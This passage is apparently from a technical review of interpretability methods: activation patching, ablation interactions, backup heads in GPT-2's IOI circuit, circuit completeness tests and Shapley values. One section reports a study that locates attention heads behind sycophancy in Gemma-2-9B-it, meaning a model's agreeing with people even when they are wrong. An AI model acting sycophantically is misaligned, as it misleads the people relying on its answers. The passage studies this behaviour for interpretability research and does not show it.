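Switching to denoising avoids any distortion from INT, because the denoising score doesn't contain it, but many heads that noising ranks highly then fall down the ranking. Denoising ranks the three name movers first, followed by three of their backups. Noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, but only head 5.5 stays there under denoising. The S-inhibition head 8.6 drops from first under noising to 133rd under denoising.

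This is because these heads help signal that a name is repeated, so that later heads can steer away from it. The corrupted prompt repeats no name and usually contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring the signal there can steer the name movers from one unrelated name to another, but they have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring the output of a name mover works because that output already contains "Mary". Denoising thus favours components that carry the finished answer, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, where it found only the final neuron.

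By my count from these scores, the top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the 26 published heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14.

Together, the two lists include 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other three, the negative name movers and backup head 11.2, are at the bottom of both rankings with clearly negative scores. A researcher who looked at both ends of both rankings would therefore find the whole circuit, along with up to 19 heads outside it.

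### The distance between the prompts

Another way to shrink INT is to choose a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one. This makes both δ_M and δ_B smaller, and the bound contains their product. For small changes, halving both roughly halves the noising and denoising scores but cuts INT to about a quarter, so the two scores move closer together.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this on IOI with symmetric token replacement, which exchanges a token for another of the same kind, such as "John" for "Mary". INT dropped sharply and the two rankings nearly matched. But noising then ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26, not even 5.5, which it had ranked second with the three unrelated names. Both prompts still contain a repeated name after such a swap, so whatever an induction head signals about repetition itself is the same in both runs, and patching that signal in either direction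 changes nothing. The scores agreed partly because the experiment no longer tested a step that the model needs.

A component's score depends on the pair of prompts used, and a small INT may only mean that the two prompts differ in few respects. Wang and colleagues ablated with an average activation, which avoids choosing a corrupted prompt. But no input produces the averaged activation, so there is no corrupted run to denoise, and the PIE and INT are undefined.

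### Remove the interaction, or report it?

Epidemiologists have faced the same choice for longer. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that statisticians often treat this term as a nuisance because it blurs the line between direct and indirect effects. They argue that it can describe a real biological process, using two simplified diseases as examples. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because otherwise it heals. This is a mediated interaction because the inflammation's effect depends on continued exposure. High radiation damages the gonads permanently, and infertility follows even after the exposure has ended, so this is pure mediation. *A nontechnical explanation of the counterfactual definition* (2021) likewise treats interactions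 in general as properties of causal effects that researchers ought to show.

The IOI heads fit the comparison quite well. A name mover's output is like the permanent damage because it produces "Mary" even in a run on the wrong names, while an induction head's output is like the inflammation because it has an effect only while the rest of the model is processing the clean sentence. Subtracting INT would hide this difference in how the heads work.

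Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree with the epidemiologists and recommend reporting INT as a diagnostic. A large value is a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt, or that a ranking by single scores will probably miss part of the mechanism. Anyone who patches in both directions already has the four runs needed to calculate INT. Some researchers patch in both directions but don't report it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the top attention layers scored much higher under noising than under denoising on 71 prompt pairs, and describes them as more necessary than sufficient. That difference is a large positive INT. The paper's ranking uses the mean of the two scores, which equals PIE + INT/2, so it includes half of the interaction without showing how large the interaction is.

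Another, simpler reason for not subtracting INT is that the noising score correctly measures something of practical interest, the effect of removing this one component from the intact model. Interactions make the score wrong only when it is read as the component's share of the behaviour, or as a prediction of what happens when other components are removed too.

A third response is to score components in sets. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches a set of heads at once in both directions, and scores the set by how much removing it destroys and how much restoring it recovers. The learning method in *Slaying the Hydra* patches many sets of heads and ranks heads higher when they belong to high-scoring sets. It can also hold some downstream heads at their original values during a patch, so that they can't compensate. In the IOI circuit, this puts the name movers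 above the backups, as expected (1.16 against 0.60), while ordinary noising puts them below (0.14 against 0.74). But holding every eligible head fixed made the resulting circuits worse on all three evaluation measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and improved only one of the three in Qwen3-1.7B.

Plain noising scores did surprisingly well in the same tests. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the top heads by signed noising score averaged 0.64 on how much of the behaviour their removal destroyed, measured on a scale that favours small circuits. The set-based method scored 0.65 with one fixed configuration per model and 0.67 when tuned for each task. Noising and the untuned method both scored 0.59 on how much of the behaviour the top heads could sustain by themselves. Training on necessity alone also did at least as well as combining it with sufficiency. Leaving INT in the score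 therefore seems to do little harm on average when the goal is to pick a useful set of heads, even though it badly misplaces particular heads, such as head 9.6.

INT is less informative about why a head is misplaced, because it combines a component's interactions with everything on the bypass into one number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the four name-mover-like backup heads and the name movers together, and found that three of the four backup heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Yet all four have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers.

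## What do joint ablations of several components reveal?

To find out which components back each other up and which depend on each other, an experimenter has to ablate several together. Wang and colleagues had found several copies of every type of head in the IOI circuit, so they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any others. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

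Some other component had to be writing "Mary" to the output. They repeated the path-patching experiment that had identified the name movers, this time after the knockout, and found that other heads now had a direct effect on the logits. They labelled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, so the label describes what these heads do once the name movers are knocked out.

The MLP layers gave a similar result. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first left the model good at the task, but knocking out all eleven later layers together left it unable to do the task. This doesn't show that the layers replace each other, because eleven small losses could add up to a large one. Testing for replacement requires comparing the joint loss with the sum of the individual losses.

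### Choosing a group and a comparison

The name movers are grouped by their shared function. Other experimenters ablate the top-ranked components, a whole layer, or heads that the model's weights seem to connect. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; a different Wang) grouped heads by how well the directions one head writes in match the directions another reads from. One group contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%.

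An experimenter can detect an interaction between heads by comparing the damage from ablating them jointly to the sum of their individual effects. Testing whether these heads matter more than others requires a comparison with random groups of heads. Neither comparison replaces the other, because ablating a group can do far more damage than ablating random heads even when the effects within the group are perfectly additive.

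Random groups need to be the same size as the chosen group, since removing more heads usually does more damage. They should also come from the same layers, because an early head can influence all later layers, but this matching is impossible if the chosen group takes up most of a layer. A stricter control uses random groups that do as much damage as the chosen one. If they produce the same finding, the finding reflects how badly the model was damaged rather than which heads were removed.

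*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) shows why random comparison groups matter. The model is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and the study ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. Ablating 20 random heads significantly reduced performance, while ablating the top-ranked heads had less effect. Without the random group, the top-ranked heads' lack of effect might have suggested that the model could lose any 20 heads without harm.

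The gap between single and group effects also varies between models. Lietzow and colleagues found that, in the vision-language model PaliGemma 3B, 35.3% of the answers flipped by the group ablation could not be flipped by ablating any single head, compared with 85.5% in Qwen-VL. One head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect in PaliGemma.

### Conditional co-ablation

Once a group ablation shows that something has taken over, the experimenter still has to find it. Gong and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set S of components that someone has already identified, such as the three name movers, and look for components whose effect grows when S is gone. The algorithm has five steps:

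1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and store the resulting logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Score each candidate by the size of its change in step 4 minus the size of its change in step 2, and rank the candidates by this score.

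The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that raises every logit equally has size zero because it leaves the probabilities the same. The method doesn't require a known correct answer or gradients. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 passes over the prompts after the intact run.

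The subtraction in step 5 separates backup heads from heads that were already important. A head that has the same effect with and without S scores zero, however large that effect is.

### Why measure anything after the removal?

Gong and colleagues prove with a small example that measurements of individual components in the intact model can be insufficient. Let p be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are ablated. A backup has activation b, which is 1 unless it is ablated, and the output score is

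p + (1 − p)b

In the intact OR model, p is 1, so ablating b changes nothing and the slope with respect to b is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant component, n, which also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. Because b and n have identical activations, slopes and single-ablation effects, any measure calculated from these three quantities must rank them equally. Once p is 0, the model's score equals b, so of the two components only the backup, b, affects it.

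The proof covers scores based on each component's own record. It doesn't rule out finding a backup in the intact model by its resemblance to the components it would replace. This works quite well for the IOI backups, as the next results show.

A second proposition explains what the growth in a component's effect measures. For any set T of components, the interaction I(T) is the part of the joint effect that smaller sets don't account for:

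I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) e(A), summed over all subsets A of T

For a single component, I is its effect, and for a pair it is the ablation interaction. Summing I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of a set gives the set's joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the same decomposition for noising.

Ablating a candidate u after S costs e(S and u) − e(S). Every term that doesn't involve u appears in both joint effects and cancels. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model then leaves

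e(S and u) − e(S) − e(u) = Σ I(R and u), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

With three name movers, the right-hand side has seven terms: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads. The experimenter gets their sum without measuring each one. But positive and negative terms can cancel, so zero growth doesn't prove there are no interactions. The identity applies to the signed changes in the logits, while the algorithm compares their sizes, so the score equals the size of the summed interactions only if u had no effect to begin with.

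### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues used zero ablation on 96 prompts, for which GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven components together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum from ablating each one alone. Within each group, the joint damage is slightly less than the sum, so the interaction is almost entirely between the groups. Treating each group as one component gives an ablation interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or +0.72. About half of the original margin remains after all eleven are ablated, so other parts of the model must still favour "Mary".

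Gong and colleagues evaluated the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. Measuring effects only after the name movers were ablated, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. Applying the subtraction to the gradient-based score raised its AUC to 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states rather than from how the change is measured.

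Although the AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight backups rank in the top eight, and six rank in the top 20.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they moved the output. With these sets as S, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Using the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, although removing them does more than four times as much damage as removing the name movers. The backups' growth is therefore not a general response to damage. Freezing the normalisation layers, another possible source of growth, raised the AUC to 0.983.

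This test favors methods that knock out the name movers, because Wang and colleagues found the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone, looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. They found five, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

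The second list also shows that the intact model contains more evidence about which heads are backups than the first proposition might suggest. On the original eight backups, ranking heads by how closely their output strength varies with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96. The attention score requires knowing what name movers do, while conditional co-ablation only requires knowing which heads they are.

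Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads compensate, since recovering the labels doesn't prove that they do. They ablated the name movers while holding other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Freezing the eight documented backups removed 0.57 of the margin, and freezing the method's top eight removed 0.90. Freezing eight random heads removed 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation. The selected heads' responses therefore help preserve the answer, and the larger loss from freezing the method's top eight suggests that the documented list is incomplete.

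### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues measured joint damage instead. The task was to continue a sequence of random tokens that had already appeared once in the prompt. In each of eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they ablated the four strongest induction heads, then also ablated either the ten heads that scored highest on conditional co-ablation or ten random heads.

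Ablating the selected heads did more damage than ablating random ones in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. It also did more damage than ablating the next ten induction heads in five of the eight. But random heads are a weak baseline. Averaged over model families, the selected heads did 6.70 times as much damage as random ones, and heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did 6.86 times as much. Ablating heads that were already important in the intact model can also do a lot of damage, so this test doesn't show that the selected heads are backups.

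A more direct test compared the ranking with how much each head compensated, measured by freezing heads one at a time. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, which covered four kinds of removed heads, but it averaged only 0.12. The method is much better supported for the IOI backups than for anything else.

### Interactions between groups in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured ablation interactions throughout the IOI circuit, replacing each ablated head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. The clearest pattern involves the four S-inhibition heads and the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply them with information. All 36 pairs with one head from each group interact negatively, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, as expected if the heads work in series.

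The dependence is usually partial. The strongest interaction, −0.503, is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. The effect is 1.21 for ablating 8.6 alone, 1.08 for 5.5 alone, and, given the interaction, about 1.79 for both. If 5.5 worked only through 8.6, the interaction would be −1.08, and ablating both would have no more effect than ablating 8.6 alone. The weakest interaction is −0.004.

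The S-inhibition heads interact positively with the two negative name movers in all eight pairs, but not because the heads are redundant. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.25. The increase is only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is already ablated, so the joint ablation leaves the logit difference lower than the sum of the two single effects would predict. This is probably because 10.7 suppresses tokens the model is already predicting, and the model predicts "Mary" less strongly without 8.6.

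Ablating more heads can do less damage. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The effect of ablating a large group is therefore not an upper limit on the effects of ablating smaller groups within it.

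### Do the two studies disagree about the backups?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the interaction between each backup head and the name movers as a group. This interaction is the growth in Gong and colleagues' identity, measured in logit difference. The table gives each backup head's effect before and after ablating the name movers.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect before | Effect after | Growth |
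|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
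| 11.2 | Prefers the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

The four heads that most resemble name movers account for only a tenth of the total growth, and three of them hardly change. More than half of the growth comes from head 11.2, which hurts the answer in the intact model but helps it after the name movers are ablated.

This can be reconciled with the high AUC, which can occur without every backup growing, and half of the backups fall outside the top eight. As a group, the backups behave similarly in both studies. Their average effect rises from 0.056 to 0.188 in the table and from 0.046 to 0.102 in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Head 10.6 also grows in both. It is still unclear which heads do most of the compensating.

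The studies' different ablation methods are probably not the main reason for the difference. When Gong and colleagues replaced zero ablation with averages, resampled activations or random values with the same statistics, the AUC stayed between 0.961 and 0.974. In the war-years task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared averaging with resampling for six pairs of MLP layers. All six interactions kept their sign, and none changed by more than 0.05. These checks are not conclusive, however, because Gong and colleagues drew their replacement values from ordinary IOI sentences at any position. Values from sentences with three unrelated names would erase different information.

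The scores differ more because conditional co-ablation counts any change in the next-token distribution. On average, only 0.2% of the backups' effect, measured by squared size, lay along the difference between the two names' logits. A head's score can therefore grow a lot even when the head hardly affects the choice between "Mary" and "John".

Wang and colleagues also assigned the original label by a head's direct effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect had grown, so head 10.10 could qualify even if its contribution stayed steady. Direct effects leave out the responses of later heads, which may offset some of the growth. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the eight heads' combined direct contribution tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68, while the average damage from ablating one of them only about doubled. Scoring the same runs both ways would show how much of the disagreement remains.

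### Heads behind sycophantic answers

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, applied pair and group ablations to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, 948 situations involving social pressure. In each one, it had to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They scored ablations by KL divergence from the intact model. These are some of the results for the warm persona:

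| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Top 6 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Top 10 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |

Jain and colleagues call the first pair synergistic and the other two redundant, and describe the redundant heads as backups that can replace each other. But heads that could replace each other would have a ratio above 1. Here, ablating 22.11 alone has an effect of 0.011, and ablating 22.10 as well reduces it to 0.004, so removing the second head undoes part of the change caused by removing the first.

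*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer that classifies jets of particles, uses "redundancy" in the same way. Two heads in its first layer have single effects that sum to 2.24 and a joint effect of 0.73. At least one of them must therefore have a single effect of 1.12 or more, so the model does better with both heads removed than with only that one removed. The heads also can't form a simple chain, because they are in the same layer and can't feed into each other. Comparing such studies requires checking the numbers, because "redundancy" can refer to interactions of opposite sign.

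The ratios in the sycophancy study could also come from the score itself, KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose ablating either of two heads shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction, and the shifts add. Ablating both then gives four times the divergence of ablating one, or twice the sum of the two separate divergences. If the shifts are in opposite directions, they cancel and the joint divergence is zero. For a pair, any ratio between 0 and 2 is therefore possible without an interaction in the logits, and for larger groups the upper limit is the number of heads. Every ratio in the table is within these limits. The results may show only which heads push the output in similar directions and which push against each other.

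Ablating the top ten heads together produced 4.4% as much divergence for the warm persona as zeroing a whole layer's output, and less than 2% as much for the other two personas. Jain and colleagues conclude that the computation is widely distributed. They don't test random sets of ten heads, so it isn't clear whether 4.4% is more than any ten heads would produce.

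## How should a circuit be tested when its parts can replace each other?

The usual test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Redundancy makes this test too easy to pass. If a model has two branches that can each do the whole task, a circuit containing only one reproduces the model's answers perfectly, and the test doesn't reveal the other. Wang and colleagues therefore judged the IOI circuit by three criteria.

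### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let C be the circuit. It is faithful if it does about as well alone as the whole model does, so that this gap is small:

|v(all) − v(C)|

For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score should be small:

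|v(C without K) − v(all without K)|

In the model with two branches, let C be the first branch and let K be all of C. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, so it fails, while the model still succeeds with its second branch. The large difference shows that something is missing from C.

Minimality tests whether a circuit C includes unnecessary heads. For every head h in C, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing h after K changes the circuit's score. We remove K first because removing a redundant head has no effect while its substitutes are present. For example, ablating induction head 5.5 lowers the IOI circuit's score from 2.12 to 0.97 when the other three induction heads are already ablated.

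This criterion is lenient. Once the name movers and negative name movers have been removed, removing backup head 9.0 only lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41, but the head still passes. Changes in either direction count, so negative name mover 10.7 passes because removing it raises the score from 3.13 to 4.07. The forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* argues that the formal versions of all three criteria can give counterintuitive results. For example, faithfulness compares two averages, so a circuit that scores too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half can look perfectly faithful.

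### The search for a bad subset

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave only small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which builds a subset one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

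The subsets it found show that the circuit is incomplete, but they are hard to interpret and don't show what is missing. One subset consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and a few other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it beats the full circuit on faithfulness. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the model did much better than the naive circuit after the same removals. But under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

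The completeness test can also be written in terms of interactions. Let O be all the heads outside the circuit. The difference between the two scores is the damage from ablating O when K has already gone:

v(all without K) − v(C without K) = e(O) + interaction between K and O

The first term on the right is the faithfulness gap, which is zero for a perfectly faithful circuit. Such a circuit is therefore complete only if no part of it interacts with the heads outside it. A backup head left in O breaks this condition when K contains the heads it can replace.

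### One removal instead of many

Sampling can easily miss the worst subsets, so later studies use a single measurement instead, removing the whole circuit and checking that the model can no longer do the task. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adopt this test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and show that its score is more stable. They repeated three existing circuit searches five times with different random seeds. The original score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 even with 30 sampled subsets, compared with at most 0.13 for the new score.

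The new test is weaker, though, because removing the whole circuit covers only the case K = C and none of the smaller subsets. A circuit that explains very little can also pass it easily. If the task depends on one indispensable head, removing that head ruins the performance, so the head alone counts as a complete circuit. The original test would reject this circuit at K = ∅, because one head can't do the task alone. Anyone using the new test therefore has to check faithfulness separately.

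### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain why the two requirements favour different circuits. They work with edges, the connections from one component (the sender) to a later one (the receiver). Ablating an edge changes what the receiver gets from that sender without affecting the sender's other connections. The edges into a receiver form one of three gates, which apply the earlier AND, OR and sum models to connections. In an AND gate the receiver needs all its senders, in an OR gate it needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes its own share of the receiver's effect.

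A search for a circuit that is both faithful and small will keep only one edge of each OR gate. One intact sender is enough to produce the receiver's full effect, so more edges would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. The search must keep every edge of an AND gate, because the receiver has no effect if any of them is missing.

The roles of AND and OR gates are reversed in a test of completeness, where removing the circuit should disable every receiver. Removing one input disables an AND gate, so the circuit needs to contain only one of its inputs. An OR gate works until all its inputs are removed, so the circuit has to contain all of them.

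| Gate | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for completeness | Edges found by noising | Edges found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one | All | One or none |
| OR | Any one | All | One or none | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

The argument treats each gate separately and assumes that the gate's receiver feeds directly into the output, as Chen and colleagues state in the first version of the paper. These simplifications matter in their own example, where component B1 needs both A1 and A2, B2 needs either A3 or A4, and the output adds B1 and B2. According to the table, the smallest complete circuit has five of the six edges and leaves out one input to B1. But removing only the edges from B1 and B2 to the output would already cut the output off from every component, so those two edges satisfy the single-removal test without any of the gates' inputs.

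Chen and colleagues tested three search methods, which differ in whether they find one edge of an OR gate or none. ACDC goes through the edges in order and permanently removes each one whose loss changes the output by less than a threshold. It removes the first edge of an OR gate, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges at once and also tends to keep one edge of the gate. The edge that survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the initial mask in EdgePruning, so different runs can return different but equally faithful circuits. EAP, a version of attribution patching for edges, scores each edge with all the others intact and finds neither edge of the gate.

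### Separating the gates

Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss branches of OR gates. Chen and colleagues run each search a second time with denoising and compare the two circuits. They label an edge AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do. The second search roughly doubles the computation, whereas testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ ablations.

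The comparison works only if the two searches are about equally strict. If the noising search keeps many more edges, some of the extra edges will be weak ADDER edges that the denoising search has cut, and they will be mislabelled as AND because they appear in only one circuit. If the denoising circuit is larger, weak ADDER edges are mislabelled as OR instead. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Mislabelling was acceptable by their measure when the circuits were about the same size, so they matched the sizes in their other experiments.

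If two circuits have the same number of edges, each must also have the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the method will report equal numbers of AND and OR edges in any model. Chen and colleagues match the sizes only roughly, so the numbers can differ somewhat, but we can still learn little about the network from a near balance between AND and OR edges.

The labels also depend on more than the gate, because an edge that appears only under noising may depend on the other senders to its receiver, as in a real AND gate, or on something elsewhere in the model. The same ambiguity affects INT for single components.

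Chen and colleagues therefore checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same receiver, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They measured how much the receiver contributed to the output, in KL divergence:

| Label | Both edges intact | Only one intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

These results are very close to what ideal gates would give. In the circuits that ACDC found, the OR edges into a receiver nearly always came from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head through OR edges. The AND edges usually came from heads with different roles, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover. This fits the idea that heads joined by an OR gate can substitute for each other, while heads joined by an AND gate perform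 separate steps.

Some arrangements don't fit the scheme. In an XOR gate, where the receiver is active if exactly one sender is, changing either sender changes the output in both the clean and the corrupted run. Both searches would find its edges, so the method would label them ADDER. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't capture XOR. For the behaviour that needs either both A and B or both C and D, neither noising nor denoising any single component has an effect, so EAP would miss all four.

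### What the search method contributes

The proportions of the three gates depend on the search method. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, EdgePruning's circuit has 605 ADDER edges, while ACDC's is more evenly divided, with between 259 and 429 edges of each type. The model and task are the same, so these counts don't measure how much redundancy there is in GPT-2 small. EdgePruning optimises the effect of individual edges, so it is more likely to leave out an edge that shares its effect with others. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output in all three methods' circuits.

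Adding denoising made the circuits more complete. The next table shows the model's accuracy on IOI after removing a 1,000-edge circuit, so lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model needs.

| Search method | Noising circuit removed | Denoising circuit removed | Combined circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EdgePruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

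The improvement is largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP finds no OR edges by noising. Most of the improvement comes from denoising alone, and combining it with noising adds only a little. The main benefit of combining them is faithfulness. The denoising circuits are much less faithful than the noising circuits, while the combined circuits are about as faithful, and more faithful for EAP. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult to show directly that their circuits are better than existing ones.

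The extra edges are more obviously useful for deleting a behaviour, because an overlooked branch of an OR gate would let the behaviour continue. On Chen and colleagues' dataset of harmful responses, the intact model scored 92.7%. Its score fell to 29.2% when they removed the circuit from EAP, 31.4% when they removed the one from EdgePruning, and 13.2% when they removed the combined circuit. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026) also aims for circuits that are both sufficient alone and necessary to the model, and adds statistical control of errors in choosing the edges.

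### Removing the circuit can do more damage than removing everything

The single-removal test relies on the assumption that removing a more complete circuit does more damage. This assumption fails for the IOI circuit, where ablating its 26 heads causes a drop of 4.75 but ablating all 144 heads in the model causes a drop of only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same order on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts can't explain it. They credit Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) with an earlier observation of this kind. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which sets out formal criteria and tests for circuits, reports that knocking out all the model's edges had less impact than knocking out only the IOI circuit's edges.

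The negative interaction between the circuit C and the other 118 heads, O, accounts for the result:

e(all) = e(C) + e(O) + interaction = 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

Ablating the circuit alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, "John", because the heads outside the circuit then push the model towards it. Ablating those heads as well recovers 1.08 of the loss. With every head ablated, nothing carries the names to the end of the sentence, so the model should have almost no preference between "Mary" and "John" on average.

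The two versions of completeness give conflicting results for the IOI circuit. The single-removal test compares the damaged model with the intact one and counts a larger difference as better, so the IOI circuit does better than a circuit containing every head. The original test compares the damaged model with one that has no heads left, and at K = C it gives an incompleteness score of 1.08. Greater damage can result from a circuit leaving out heads that favour the wrong answer, so it doesn't necessarily show that the circuit is complete.

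The interaction also affects faithfulness, because the faithfulness gap, e(O), is the joint effect of ablating 118 heads and includes all the interactions among them. A small gap could occur because the heads outside the circuit do nothing or because their large effects cancel. Here the gap is 1.44, compared with the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues measured using a different ablation method.

The circuit's contribution can be expressed as a share of the total effect of 3.68 in two ways. Adding the circuit to a model with every head ablated restores 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, or 61%, while removing it from the intact model causes a drop of 4.75, or 129%. These are the denoising and noising scores of the circuit treated as one large component. Apart from rounding, the first score minus the second equals the interaction of 2.52 with its sign reversed. The interaction can't be calculated from the circuit's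 faithfulness alone, but two further measurements are enough, one with the circuit removed and one with every head removed.

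## Can the Shapley value divide credit fairly among components?

Removing the IOI circuit from the intact model causes a drop equal to 129% of the heads' total effect, while adding it to a fully ablated model restores only 61%. The Shapley value averages what a component adds over every possible order of adding the components. If the circuit counts as one component and the other 118 heads as a second, there are only two orders, so the circuit gets the average of the two figures, 95%, and the other heads get the remaining 5%.

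### The definition and the four conditions

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in game theory, as a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are components and the earnings are the output score v, measured from the score of the fully ablated model so that v(none) is zero. For n components, the value of component i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P and i) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders

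P is the set of components that come before i in the order. Suppose that A and B are each enough for 2 points, and that C adds 1 point whatever else is there:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three Shapley values sum to the full score of 3. Ablating one component at a time gives 0, 0 and 1, a total of 1, and restoring one at a time gives 2, 2 and 1, a total of 5. But Shapley values only have to add up for the whole set. Removing A and C together lowers the score by only 1, although their values sum to 2.

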